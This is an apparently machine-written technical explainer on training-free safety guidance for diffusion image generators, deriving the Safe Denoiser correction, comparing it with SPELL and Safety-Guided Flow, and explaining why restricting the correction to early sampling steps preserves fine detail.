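# Why applying safety guidance only in early diffusion sampling steps can preserve fine detail in generated images

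## How diffusion models build an image and how guidance steers them

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of text-to-image generators, works this way. Because the image forms gradually, software can adjust it as it forms. Safety guidance is any change to these sampling steps meant to keep unsafe content out of the finished image. One kind pushes each new image away from a set of unsafe reference images.

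If a prompt would ordinarily produce a nude figure and safety guidance acts at every sampling step, the result may be a clothed figure with smeared hair, skin and fabric. If the guidance acts only in roughly the first fifth of the steps, the figure can stay clothed and the hair can come out sharp. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* that their Safe Denoiser hurt image quality when it ran into the final steps, and they confined it to the beginning. Both the detail this can preserve and the safety it gives up depend on the order in which a diffusion model settles the parts of an image.

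### Adding noise and taking it away

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It takes a clean image x and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, an independent random value for each number in the image:

xₜ = αₜ x + σₜ ε

The coefficients αₜ and σₜ set how much image and how much noise the mixture contains. During generation, time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), and many programs number the same range from 1000 to 0. Early steps are therefore near t = 1 and late steps near t = 0, although some papers call the high indices "later timesteps". The simplest schedule, common in the newer models called flow-matching models, sets αₜ = 1 − t and σₜ = t. Other models use different schedules, so the amount of noise at t = 0.5 varies from one to another.

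A neural network then learns to undo the mixing. It receives xₜ and t, and training penalises the squared error of its prediction. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind xₜ, each weighted by its probability. This average is the denoiser:

D(xₜ) = E[x | xₜ]

The clean estimate is the model's prediction, at a given step, of the finished image. Near t = 1, almost any image could lie behind the noise, so the estimate is an average over many candidates and looks blurry. As t approaches 0, few candidates remain and the estimate becomes sharp. Many networks predict the noise instead of the image, but the two predictions are interchangeable because subtracting the predicted noise from xₜ and dividing by αₜ gives the clean estimate.

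To move from time t to a slightly smaller time s, a deterministic sampler takes the clean estimate and puts a reduced amount of noise back. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, write the step as

xₛ = αₛ D(xₜ) + (σₛ/σₜ) (xₜ − αₜ D(xₜ))

The second bracket, divided by σₜ, is the noise that the current clean estimate implies. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, uses the same relation to derive the DDIM sampler. With this kind of step, the same starting noise always yields the same image. Other samplers, including the one in the Safe Denoiser's main experiments, add fresh noise at each step.

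On the simplest schedule the formula reduces to a weighted average:

xₛ = (s/t) xₜ + (1 − s/t) D(xₜ)

With fifty equal steps, the first one, from t = 1 to 0.98, gives the clean estimate a weight of 2 percent. The step from 0.10 to 0.08 gives it 20 percent, and the last step gives it 100 percent, so the output is the clean estimate. A change to the clean estimate in the first step therefore has little immediate effect on the image, and dozens of later steps can rework it, while a change in the last step appears in full in the output.

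Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* that working in this lower-dimensional latent space saves memory and computation. Here xₜ stands for a noisy latent, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. The compression is nonlinear, but *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) argues that it must preserve the image's spatial correlations to work. Coarse and fine structure in the latent therefore largely correspond to coarse and fine structure in the image.

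### Why layout comes before texture

The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes generation as refining coarse structures into fine details. This order follows from a statistical property of images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies, measured in cycles across the picture. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) links low frequencies to object layout and overall meaning, and high frequencies to texture, sharp edges and readable text.

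Natural images have far more power at low frequencies than at high ones. The power falls roughly as 1/f^β, and Xiao, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, give a typical β between 2 and 3. They found a similar decay in the latents of current image and video models. Gaussian noise has no such slope: its power is the same at every frequency. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, express the consequence as a signal-to-noise ratio for each frequency, which in the notation above is

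SNR(f, t) = αₜ² P(f) / σₜ²

where P(f) is the power of clean images at frequency f. At any given moment αₜ and σₜ are the same for all frequencies, so the ratio is always worst for the finest patterns. They are the first to vanish when noise is added and the last to return when it is removed.

To illustrate the spacing, suppose the signal has power P(f) = 1024/f², the noise has power 1, and the schedule is the simplest one. Signal and noise are then equal at t = 32/(32 + f). If each wave's strength also follows a Gaussian distribution across images, a simplification Xiao and colleagues also make, an ideal estimate of the clean image recovers a fraction SNR/(1 + SNR) of the wave's power.

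| Cycles across the picture | Signal equals noise at | Recovered at t = 0.95 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = 0.97 | 74% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 8 | t = 0.80 | 4% | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 32 | t = 0.50 | under 1% | 6% | 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 128 | t = 0.20 | under 1% | under 1% | 6% | 50% | 96% |

At t = 0.8, the estimate of the clean image contains nearly all of the broadest pattern but almost none of the finest. A correction at this point can still change where a body is or what it wears, and it does little damage to details such as hair or fabric weave because the model has barely begun to produce them.

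The change around each crossing point is gradual, so fine detail is faintly present well before it dominates. Xiao and colleagues derive a stricter threshold, the time at which a frequency first makes a noticeable difference to the ideal prediction. With a tolerance of 1 percent of the noise power, their formula puts that time at t = 0.72 for the 128-cycle pattern in the example, long before signal and noise are equal.

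Trained networks behave much like the ideal one. In *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026) compared the model's estimate of the clean image at each step with the final result to measure how much of each frequency band the model had already resolved. Low frequencies resolved early, while high frequencies progressed slowly and were complete only at the very end of sampling.

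The coarse-to-fine order depends on the noise used in training. Falck and colleagues trained models with noise shaped to match the spectrum of the data, so that every frequency had the same signal-to-noise ratio at every moment. The order disappeared, and the models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks. Arguments for early steering that rely on this order therefore apply to models trained with ordinary white noise, but may not apply to others. The experiments also showed that ordinary models have trouble with fine detail even without safety guidance. A simple classifier using two summary statistics of the high frequencies could tell their images from real ones, but it did poorly on images from the models trained with reshaped noise.

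### When the subject is decided

Frequencies account for an image's layout and texture but not its subject, such as nudity, which is what a safety method targets. Researchers study how the subject is determined by looking at critical windows, the short stretches of sampling in which the model settles on one kind of image over another. Marvin Li and Sitan Chen developed a theory of these windows in 2024, and Antonio Sclocchi, Alessandro Favero and Matthieu Wyart described a related phase transition, in which the image's class changes abruptly at a particular noise level.

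Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, work out the simplest case, data that form two round Gaussian clusters. The window sits around the time ln ‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ measures how far apart the clusters are, and its width does not depend on the number of dimensions. At roughly that time, the noising process has shrunk the gap between the clusters to the width of the noise. As with frequencies, a distinction becomes available once it stands out from the noise. For data with features at several scales, *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) cites a generalisation in which the windows follow one another, from large spatial scales to finer ones.

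In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for these windows in two trained generators. They added noise to a clean image up to some time t, let the model denoise it without a label or prompt, and checked whether the result still belonged to the same class. For DiT-XL, which generates images from ImageNet class labels, the class began to change abruptly at around t = 0.5. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold was very close to t = 1. The pixel-by-pixel error rose smoothly, so an average over pixels can fail to show a change of subject.

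In a second test, DiT-XL received the class label for only part of the run. It produced a recognisable golden retriever when it had the label only between t = 0.7 and t = 0.2. When it had the label everywhere except that stretch, the result was much worse, though local textures could still look plausible. The team also restricted each image patch to information from its neighbours, and the dog was more coherent when this restriction applied outside the same stretch than inside it. This suggests that late steps rely mostly on local information, so the model can finish a dog's nose from the snout around it.

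Safety guidance aimed at an image's subject has to act before the window closes. After that, it mostly affects texture. The window comes at different steps in different models, so a cut-off that suits one may not suit another. Based on these two models, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the subject is settled earlier in stronger ones, but they leave testing this to future work.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* uses a two-cluster example to illustrate that, with deterministic sampling, the starting noise fixes the class, whereas with a sufficiently random sampler the class stays open until the window. Guidance can still push a deterministically sampled image across the boundary between two subjects, which is easier while the two are hard to tell apart.

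An earlier push does not always have a larger effect. In *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 128 sampling steps into eight consecutive windows and applied wave-shaped pushes in one window at a time. They sized the pushes so that each made the sampling path equally distinguishable, statistically, from an undisturbed one. In JiT-B, a generator that works directly on pixels, all four tested patterns had their largest effect in the first window and smaller effects in later ones. In ADM, an older pixel model, the same was true of a uniform shift, but a fine pattern had its largest effect in the fourth window. In DiT, the uniform shift had its largest effect in the third window and the finest pattern in the fifth.

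The measurements also suggest that early pushes affect fine detail. In the first window of JiT-B, the fine pattern moved only about a ninth as far as the uniform one, but nearly four times as far relative to how much each normally varies between images. In ADM, the fine pattern moved less than the uniform one by both measures. Every push had the same budget, and a given displacement uses more of that budget where the sampler adds less noise. Late pushes were therefore smaller in raw size than they would be under a correction without such a budget.

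### Guidance and negative prompts

A text-to-image model needs a way to follow its prompt closely. The standard one is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a replacement for an earlier technique that needed a separately trained image classifier. During training the prompt or label is dropped at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with it and without it. At each sampling step the network then makes two clean estimates, D(xₜ, c) with the prompt c and D(xₜ) without, and the sampler uses

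D(xₜ) + λ (D(xₜ, c) − D(xₜ))

The bracketed difference is the direction in which the prompt changes the picture. At λ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompted estimate, and larger values increase the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans write the same rule for predicted noise, with weights 1 + w and −w, so λ = 1 + w.

The exaggeration trades variety for quality. In a toy example with three Gaussian classes, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance pushes each class away from the others and packs it into a smaller region. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that guidance at a scale of 1.5 improved the FID of the generator DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better.

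A negative prompt uses the same arithmetic to keep something out. Users found that they could put a description of unwanted content, n, in place of the empty prompt. *VSF* (2025), a paper on negative guidance in fast generators, gives the usual form, here written for clean estimates with p as the ordinary prompt:

D(xₜ, n) + λ (D(xₜ, p) − D(xₜ, n))

At λ = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, this equals 7.5 times the wanted estimate minus 6.5 times the unwanted one. Kim and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the empty-prompt estimate as the starting point and adds the bracketed term to it. Both forms change only the clean estimate, which the sampler then uses in its usual step formula to update the image. The Safe Denoiser also changes the clean estimate, but it uses a term computed from stored images instead of a negative text prompt.

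Ordinary guidance matters less towards the end of sampling. To save time, Golnari, Yao and He (2023), in *Selective Guidance*, switched off the unprompted half of the calculation in part of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion, leaving only the prompted estimate. Image quality improved when they moved the switched-off quarter of the steps from the start of the run towards the end. Six people compared images made with guidance off in the last fifth of the steps with fully guided images for 60 prompts. They found the two similar in 68 percent of judgements, preferred the fully guided image in 21 percent and preferred the other in 11 percent. With guidance off in 40 percent of the steps, one picture of wild turkeys lost the third bird in the distance until the researchers raised the guidance scale.

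The experiment is small, and removing guidance late differs from adding a safety correction late. Still, the experiment shows that a model can finish an image well without much guidance in the last steps.

### How researchers measure safety and quality

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of generated images that the nudity classifier NudeNet scores above 0.6. It is usually measured on prompts written to defeat safety measures, and a lower rate is safer. The toxic rate is the average NudeNet score, so it also reflects images below the threshold. For wider categories such as violence and self-harm, Kim and colleagues use the inappropriate probability, a score from the classifier Q16.

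Image quality has to be measured separately, because a generator that produced only grey squares would have a perfect attack success rate. In the Safe Denoiser experiments, FID compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes. FID scores the batch as a whole, not individual images, so it is unclear how well it detects lost fine detail. The CLIP score uses a network trained on pairs of images and text to estimate how closely an image matches its prompt, and higher is better.

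Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim and colleagues use precision to measure fidelity and recall to measure diversity. They also use the Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of images is without comparing them to real ones. The aesthetic score is a trained network's prediction of how attractive people would find an image.

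## How a set of unsafe images becomes a correction during sampling

If some of the images that could lie behind the current noisy one are unsafe, they pull the clean estimate D(xₜ) towards themselves. The Safe Denoiser removes this pull before the sampler uses the estimate. Kim and colleagues derived the exact size of the correction, but computing it would require the model's whole training set, so their program approximates it.

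### The exact correction

Suppose that every image is either safe or unsafe, and let u be the probability that the image behind xₜ is unsafe. Call the average over the safe candidates alone the safe estimate, S(xₜ), and the average over the unsafe ones the unsafe estimate, U(xₜ). The overall average combines the two in proportion to their probabilities:

D(xₜ) = (1 − u) S(xₜ) + u U(xₜ)

Solving for the safe estimate gives

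S(xₜ) = D(xₜ) + β*(xₜ) (D(xₜ) − U(xₜ)), with β*(xₜ) = u/(1 − u)

This is the Safe Denoiser theorem. Kim and colleagues prove it by splitting the integral behind D(xₜ) into a safe and an unsafe part, and they write the weight as

β*(xₜ) = Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t(xₜ) / (Z_safe p_safe,t(xₜ))

Here Z_safe and Z_unsafe are the shares of safe and unsafe images in the data. The densities p_safe,t and p_unsafe,t measure how likely the noising process is to produce xₜ from a safe or an unsafe image. The ratio is the odds that the image behind xₜ is unsafe, u/(1 − u).

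The formula has the same structure as classifier-free guidance, but the data, rather than the user, determine the weight β*, which changes as the image forms. When the probability of an unsafe result, u, is very low, β* is close to zero and the estimate hardly changes. At u = 50 percent, β* is 1, and at 90 percent it is 9.

A model trained only on the safe images would have S(xₜ) as its ideal denoiser, so a sampler that used S(xₜ) at every step would generate only safe images, in the same proportions as the original data. The identity holds at every noise level, including the last steps. If the correction spoils images late in sampling, the cause must be the approximations, including the trained network's errors.

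Even the exact weight would be hard to use if a program had to estimate u. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) applies a related weight to negative guidance, so the push vanishes where the unwanted content is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) argues that such a weight becomes extremely sensitive when the probability is close to 1 and amplifies estimation errors. For example, if u is 98 percent, the correct weight is 49, but an estimate of 99 percent gives a weight of 99.

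In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) extend the theorem to models that generate text. They assume that safe data far outnumber unsafe data. The algebra works for any u below 1, but they make this assumption because, if much of the data were unsafe, the correction would have to remove much of what the model had learned. In that case, they recommend retraining.

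### An example with two images

The theorem is easy to check when each image is a single number. Suppose an image drawn from the data is −1 (safe) with probability 0.9 and +1 (unsafe) with probability 0.1. Let αₜ = 1 and σₜ = 1, and say the sampler has reached xₜ = 0.5.

The noisy value is closer to the unsafe image. Up to a common factor, the density of reaching 0.5 from −1 is exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.325, and from +1 it is exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.882. Multiplying by the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.292 and 0.088. The chance that the image is unsafe is therefore 0.088/(0.292 + 0.088), or about 23 percent, and the rest follows:

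- data estimate: 0.768 × (−1) + 0.232 × (+1) = −0.536
- weight: β* = 0.088/0.292 = 0.302
- safe estimate: −0.536 + 0.302 × (−0.536 − 1) = −1

The result is exactly the safe image because there is only one safe image. With half the weight, the estimate would be −0.77, still shifted toward the unsafe image, and with twice the weight it would be −1.46, which matches no image in the data.

Kim and colleagues varied the weight in the same way in a two-dimensional simulation. With half the theoretical weight, some samples still landed in the unsafe region. With the full theoretical weight, the samples avoided that region and covered the whole safe region. Twice the theoretical weight also pushed samples out of the safe area next to the unsafe data.

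### What the program computes

The network already supplies D(xₜ), so the program has to find the unsafe estimate and the weight. For the unsafe estimate it uses N stored images y₁, …, y_N, the unsafe reference set:

U(xₜ) ≈ Σₙ wₙ yₙ, with wₙ = qₜ(xₜ | yₙ) / Σₘ qₜ(xₜ | yₘ)

The term qₜ(xₜ | y) is the density of reaching xₜ by adding noise to the image y. With Gaussian noise it is proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − αₜ y‖² / (2σₜ²)), so references that resemble the current noisy image receive the most weight. The weighted average is what an ideal denoiser would predict if the N stored images were its entire training set. It is closer to the true unsafe estimate when these images better represent everything unsafe the model can produce.

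The weight is harder to compute. Its numerator needs only unsafe images, and an average over the reference set can estimate it. The denominator would require a comparison with all the safe training images, which number in the billions for a model such as Stable Diffusion, at every sampling step. Kim and colleagues therefore replace everything except the unsafe density with a constant η that the user sets:

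β*(xₜ) ≈ η β(xₜ), with β(xₜ) = (1/N) Σₙ qₜ(xₜ | yₙ)

The argument for the approximation is that the unsafe density follows the overall trend of β*, since both rise as xₜ becomes more likely to be unsafe. This is often true, but the two-point example shows how the approximation can fail. In the table below, η is set so that the approximate weight equals the exact one at xₜ = 0.5.

| xₜ | Chance of unsafe image | Data estimate | Exact weight | Approximate weight | Estimate with approximate weight |
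|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.80 | 0.11 | 0.21 | −1.17 |
| 0.5 | 23% | −0.54 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 45% | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.34 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.72 | 6.07 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The exact weight gives −1 in every row. The approximate weight makes the correction too strong at xₜ = 0, where the image is probably safe, and almost zero at xₜ = 2, where it is probably unsafe. Because xₜ = 2 is past the unsafe image, the unsafe density is falling there, but the safe density is falling much faster, so the odds that the image is unsafe keep rising.

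The image-generation code makes a further change, which Kim and colleagues describe in an appendix to *Safety-Guided Flow*. It replaces the noise density with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two images:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2h²))

The width h is fixed, whereas the true density narrows as the noise decreases. The code also compares the references with the clean estimate instead of the noisy image, which keeps the distances more stable. The conference poster by Kim and colleagues likewise states that the program implements qₜ as this type of kernel, a radial basis function or RBF. Writing D for D(xₜ), the correction becomes

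D′ = D + η Z(D) (D − Û(D))

where Z(D) = (1/N) Σₙ k(D, yₙ) is the average similarity to the references, and Û(D) is their average weighted by similarity.

Using the clean estimate removes the problem in the last row of the table. In that example D always lies between −1 and +1, so its similarity to the unsafe image rises steadily with u. But the kernel never exceeds 1, so the weight in this formula never exceeds η. With η = 0.33, one of the published settings, the exact weight would exceed η once the chance of an unsafe image reached 25 percent. Above that chance, the practical correction is weaker than the theorem requires. The correction can also be too strong for a harmless image that resembles the references, because the calculation includes no safe images to offset the similarity.

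One corrected sampling step runs as follows:

1. The network computes the clean estimate D from the noisy image.
2. The program measures the distance from D to each stored image and converts it into a similarity.
3. It averages the references, weighted by similarity, to get the unsafe estimate, and averages the similarities to get the strength of the push.
4. It sets the strength to zero outside the early window or, when a text-based safety method is also in use, if the strength is below a threshold.
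5. It moves D away from the unsafe estimate, adds any guidance from the prompt, and passes the result to the sampler.

Images that are already far from the references fall below the threshold and are not corrected. As Kim and colleagues raised the threshold, the attack success rate first fell and then rose. Correcting only the images above an intermediate threshold worked better than correcting every image, and a very high threshold turned the correction off.

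### Reference images and settings

Kim and colleagues built the reference set for nudity from images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated for I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts covering sexual content, violence, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. They kept the 515 images that NudeNet scored above 0.6. For the wider range of unsafe content, they drew 3,000 of the I2P images at random, as many as their computing resources allowed. Because the references come from the same model that the main experiments test, they may be less representative of another model's unsafe output.

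The method used η = 0.33 and a kernel width of 3.15 when combined with SAFREE, a text-based safety method, and η = 0.03 and a width of 1.0 when combined with SLD, another text-based method.

The width controls how many references contribute to the unsafe estimate. Suppose three stored images lie at squared distances of 4, 6 and 10 from the clean estimate. With a width of 1.0, the nearest receives 71 percent of the weight and the farthest 4 percent. With a width of 3.15, they receive 38 and 28 percent, so the unsafe estimate is close to a plain average of the three. The push is also stronger with the SAFREE settings than with the SLD settings. At these distances, the average similarity multiplied by η is about 0.24 with SAFREE and 0.002 with SLD.

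These numbers do not carry over directly to other models or tasks. Squared distance adds up over every value in a latent, so a suitable width depends on the latent's size and on how the program scales distances. Kim and colleagues used ten reference photographs, a width of 13.15 and a scaling factor of 0.69 to stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing a memorised photograph of a real person. They list the need to tune such settings as a limitation of the method.

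Yusuf and colleagues had similar difficulties with text. Their models start with a sequence of blanks and gradually fill in words. Under the exact noise density, any reference text that didn't match a word already filled in received zero weight, and within a few steps no references were left. They switched to a relaxed score that allows mismatches. They also had to divide by the length of the text, because the strength otherwise rounded to zero at any practical value of η. After listing these approximations, they write that their method is "not a safety certificate". The same applies to the image version, which also relies on a finite reference set, a substitute for the noise density and a weight based on unsafe data alone.

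### Adding the correction to a prompted model

*SAFREE* (2024) introduced a filter that finds words linked to unsafe concepts in a prompt and shifts their embeddings, the numerical codes that the generator reads, away from a predefined toxic region. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), or SLD, adds a guidance term that steers away from a predefined set of unsafe concepts, with a strength that varies during sampling. Neither method requires retraining the generator, and the Safe Denoiser can work alongside either of them. With SAFREE the final estimate is

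D′(xₜ) + λ (D(xₜ, c̃) − D(xₜ))

where c̃ is the filtered prompt and λ the usual guidance scale. With SLD it is

D′(xₜ) + λ (D(xₜ, c) − D(xₜ)) − μ (D(xₜ, n) − D(xₜ))

where c is the original prompt, n describes the unsafe concepts and μ is SLD's varying strength.

Both formulas correct only the unprompted estimate, then add the prompt term multiplied by λ. If a prompt asks for a nude figure, an unsafe result is much more likely than without the prompt, but the weight reflects this only through the effect of earlier steps on xₜ. *Shielded Diffusion* (Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) points out that with classifier-free guidance it is unclear what distribution the final images follow. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not extend to the combined formula, even if η β matched β* exactly.

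Combining the reference images with a text filter still has an advantage. The filter has to detect something in the prompt, while the reference images work the same way whatever the prompt contains. Kim and colleagues tested the combination on 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an attack that elicits sexual images with prompts that often contain no explicit sexual words. Without protection, 96.2 percent of the images counted as successful attacks. SAFREE lowered the rate to 60.1 percent, the Safe Denoiser alone to 63.3 percent and the two together to 46.9 percent. The reference images evidently prevent some attacks that the text filter misses. But the practical version falls far short of the exact correction, which would bring the rate close to zero.

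### Sparse repellency

Kirchhof and colleagues developed a simpler way to keep images away from a reference set, called sparse repellency or SPELL. They wanted to stop generators from copying protected images and from producing near-identical pictures for the same prompt. SPELL places a ball of radius r, a shield, around each reference and acts only when the clean estimate falls inside one:

D′ = D + Σₖ max(0, r/‖D − yₖ‖ − 1) (D − yₖ)

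The formula moves the estimate directly away from the ball's centre, just far enough to take it out of the ball. With a radius of 20, an estimate 15 from the centre moves outwards by 5, and one 5 from the centre moves by 15. An estimate 25 from the centre is already outside, so it stays where it is. An optional multiplier, often 1.6 in the experiments, pushes the estimate beyond the edge so that the image leaves the ball earlier.

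In theory, SPELL and the Safe Denoiser have the same goal. Kirchhof and colleagues start from the exact rule for making a diffusion model finish outside a forbidden region. The rule adds the gradient of log(1 − u) to the score, which is the direction in which noisy images become more probable. This is equivalent to adding (σₜ²/αₜ) ∇ log(1 − u) to the clean estimate. In the two-point example, the gradient is −2u, or −0.464, which moves the estimate from −0.536 to −1, the same result the theorem gives.

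The gradient is usually impossible to compute, so the team first approximated it by assuming that the clean image follows a Gaussian distribution around the clean estimate. This produced a soft push that faded with distance, somewhat like the Safe Denoiser's. The team had trouble setting its strength, which depends on the unknown likelihood of the shields. The push also never reached exactly zero, so it disturbed every image a little. They chose the hard radius instead, partly because it required much less computation.

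If no two shields overlap, the radius also guarantees that the finished image is outside all of them, because the corrected estimate is always outside and the output equals that estimate at the final step. Most of SPELL's interventions happen early, but it must remain available until the end, so a fixed cut-off would remove the guarantee. Where shields overlap, an estimate midway between two references can receive opposite pushes that cancel out. Kirchhof and colleagues did not see this in practice, even with 1.2 million references.

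The guarantee is weaker for nudity than it sounds, because it concerns distance in latent space. Kirchhof and colleagues observed that nearby latents have similar colours and compositions, so a nude figure in a new pose against a new background could lie outside every shield. The Safe Denoiser also uses latent distance and has the same weakness, though its wider kernel lets a reference influence more distant images. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a space that reflects meaning, but leave this for future work.

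The radius, like the kernel width, needs tuning for each model. Kirchhof and colleagues tried 16 values, up to twice the median distance between generated latents, and settled on 20 for Latent Diffusion, 45 for MDTv2 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3. The chosen radii differ partly because the models work in latent spaces of different sizes.

### Safety-Guided Flow

Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) starts from a measure of how far an image is from the whole reference set. The measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of points based on a kernel. For a single image x it is

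E(x) = k(x, x) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/N) Σᵢ k(x, yᵢ)

The first term always equals 1 with the kernel above, and the second compares the references only with one another. Only the last term changes with x, so E rises exactly when the average similarity between the image and the references falls. Its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is

∇E(x) = (2/h²) Z(x) (x − Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ)

where Z(x) is again the average similarity and each wᵢ is a reference's share of the total. SGF evaluates this at the clean estimate and takes a step of size λ(t):

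D′ = D + λ(t) ∇E(D)

A separate theorem in the same paper concerns when λ(t) should be large.

The bracket in the gradient is the difference between the clean estimate and the weighted average of the references, and Z is the strength that the Safe Denoiser uses. With the same kernel width, the two corrections therefore differ only by a constant factor, and setting λ = ηh²/2 in SGF gives the Safe Denoiser. The SAFREE settings correspond to λ = 1.64 and the SLD settings to λ = 0.015. The equivalence with SGF holds for the Safe Denoiser as implemented in its code. The exact weight β* also depends on the density of safe images, which does not appear in E, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to SGF.

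SPELL fits less closely. With a single reference at distance d, both methods push directly away from the reference. Inside the radius r, SPELL's push has length a(r − d), where a is a strength setting, and SGF's has length λ(2d/h²) exp(−d²/(2h²)). Kim and colleagues show that some kernel width h makes the two lengths equal at a chosen distance d₀ inside the radius, provided that a(r − d₀)d₀/(4λ) is no larger than 1/e, about 0.37. Switching SGF off outside the radius then gives a version of SPELL.

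The two pushes agree at d₀ but can differ greatly elsewhere. Take r = 2, d₀ = 1 and a = λ = 1, for which the matching width is about 1.18. At distance 1, both pushes have length 1. At distance 0.2, SPELL's push is 1.8 and SGF's is only 0.28, while at distance 1.8, SPELL's is 0.2 and SGF's is 0.81. SPELL pushes hardest when the estimate almost coincides with a reference, whereas a Gaussian kernel hardly pushes there and is strongest at a distance equal to its width. This difference matters most for preventing exact copies and less for preventing nudity, where an image is unlikely to match a reference so closely.

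In practice, SGF differs from the Safe Denoiser mainly in how it sets the kernel width. At each call, the code finds the second- to fourth-nearest references and averages their squared distances from the clean estimate. It then sets the width so that a reference at that average distance has a similarity of 0.05. This removes the need to pick a width by hand for every model, but it also means that the references still push when they are all far away. If every distance doubles, the width doubles too, and the push only halves. With a fixed width, the push would shrink much faster and leave a distant, harmless image almost untouched.

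### Computing cost

None of these corrections needs another pass through the neural network, which takes most of the time in image generation. The program only compares the clean estimate with the stored images and averages them, which a graphics card can do for many stored images at once.

On an RTX 4090, Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 3.18 seconds per image, and SAFREE raised this to 4.22 seconds. Adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE brought the time to 4.24 seconds with 515 references and 4.29 with 3,000. Adding SGF instead was slightly slower, at 4.32 seconds with 515 references and 4.70 with 3,200, because SGF sorts the distances to set its kernel width. Limiting the correction to the early steps therefore saves very little time, so it has to be justified by its effect on image quality and safety.

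Generation takes longer with much larger reference sets. Kirchhof and colleagues used SPELL to shield all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They could not compare each estimate with every image, so they used an approximate search for the nearest ones. The quickest search raised generation time from 2.43 to 4.63 seconds per image and cut the share of generated images that fell inside a shield from 7.6 to 1.08 percent. The most thorough search raised the time to 13.54 seconds and cut the share to 0.16 percent.

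## Why the correction damages fine detail in the last steps

Kim and colleagues explain the late loss of image quality in one sentence, saying that the weighted sum of unsafe images "acts as a structural noise for detailed denoising". They do not define structural noise or test the explanation separately. In an appendix, they add that the method can skip the late steps because it aims to prevent images that are harmful as a whole, and in those steps the model is mostly refining details.

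The explanation holds only if the late correction contains fine detail that does not belong in the picture, this detail reaches the finished image, and the remaining sampling steps fail to remove it. Kim and colleagues do not work through this argument, but most of it follows from the published formulas, and small worked examples show how large the effects could be. The examples also suggest another cause. For a safe image, the practical correction stays on in the last steps, when the exact correction would have faded to almost nothing.

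### What the correction contains

Let k stand for the practical weight η Z(D). The corrected clean estimate is then

D′ = (1 + k) D − k Û

The correction combines an exaggerated copy of the current estimate, D, with a faint negative of the reference average. Near the start of sampling, D contains little fine detail because noise still hides it. An average of many unrelated images is also smooth, because their edges and textures fall in different places and mostly cancel. An equally weighted average of 515 unrelated images keeps about 1/515, or 0.2 percent, of the fine-detail power of a single image. The difference between D and the reference average is therefore coarse at this stage, for example a large area of skin tone in the middle of the frame.

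By the last steps D is sharp, and the content of Û depends on the kernel. Under the exact noise density, the kernel narrows as the noise decreases. Its width on the scale of clean images is σₜ/αₜ, which on the simplest schedule is 9 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.1. If the squared distances of two references from the rescaled noisy image xₜ/αₜ differ by 2, the references receive almost equal weights at t = 0.9. The nearer one receives 73 percent of the weight at t = 0.5 and all of it, to more than 30 decimal places, at t = 0.1. Real latents hold thousands of values, so their squared distances can differ by far more than 2, and a single reference can receive nearly all the weight much earlier in sampling. A late correction with the exact density would therefore subtract one stored image, including its edges and textures.

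The kernel in the code has a fixed width of 3.15, so the nearer of the two references receives 52 percent of the weight at every step and the unsafe average remains a blend. In the earlier example of three references at squared distances of 4, 6 and 10, k is about 0.24. The corrected estimate then contains the image's own detail at 124 percent of its proper strength, plus faint negative copies of the three references at 9, 8 and 7 percent. If one reference held all the weight, there would be a single negative copy at 24 percent.

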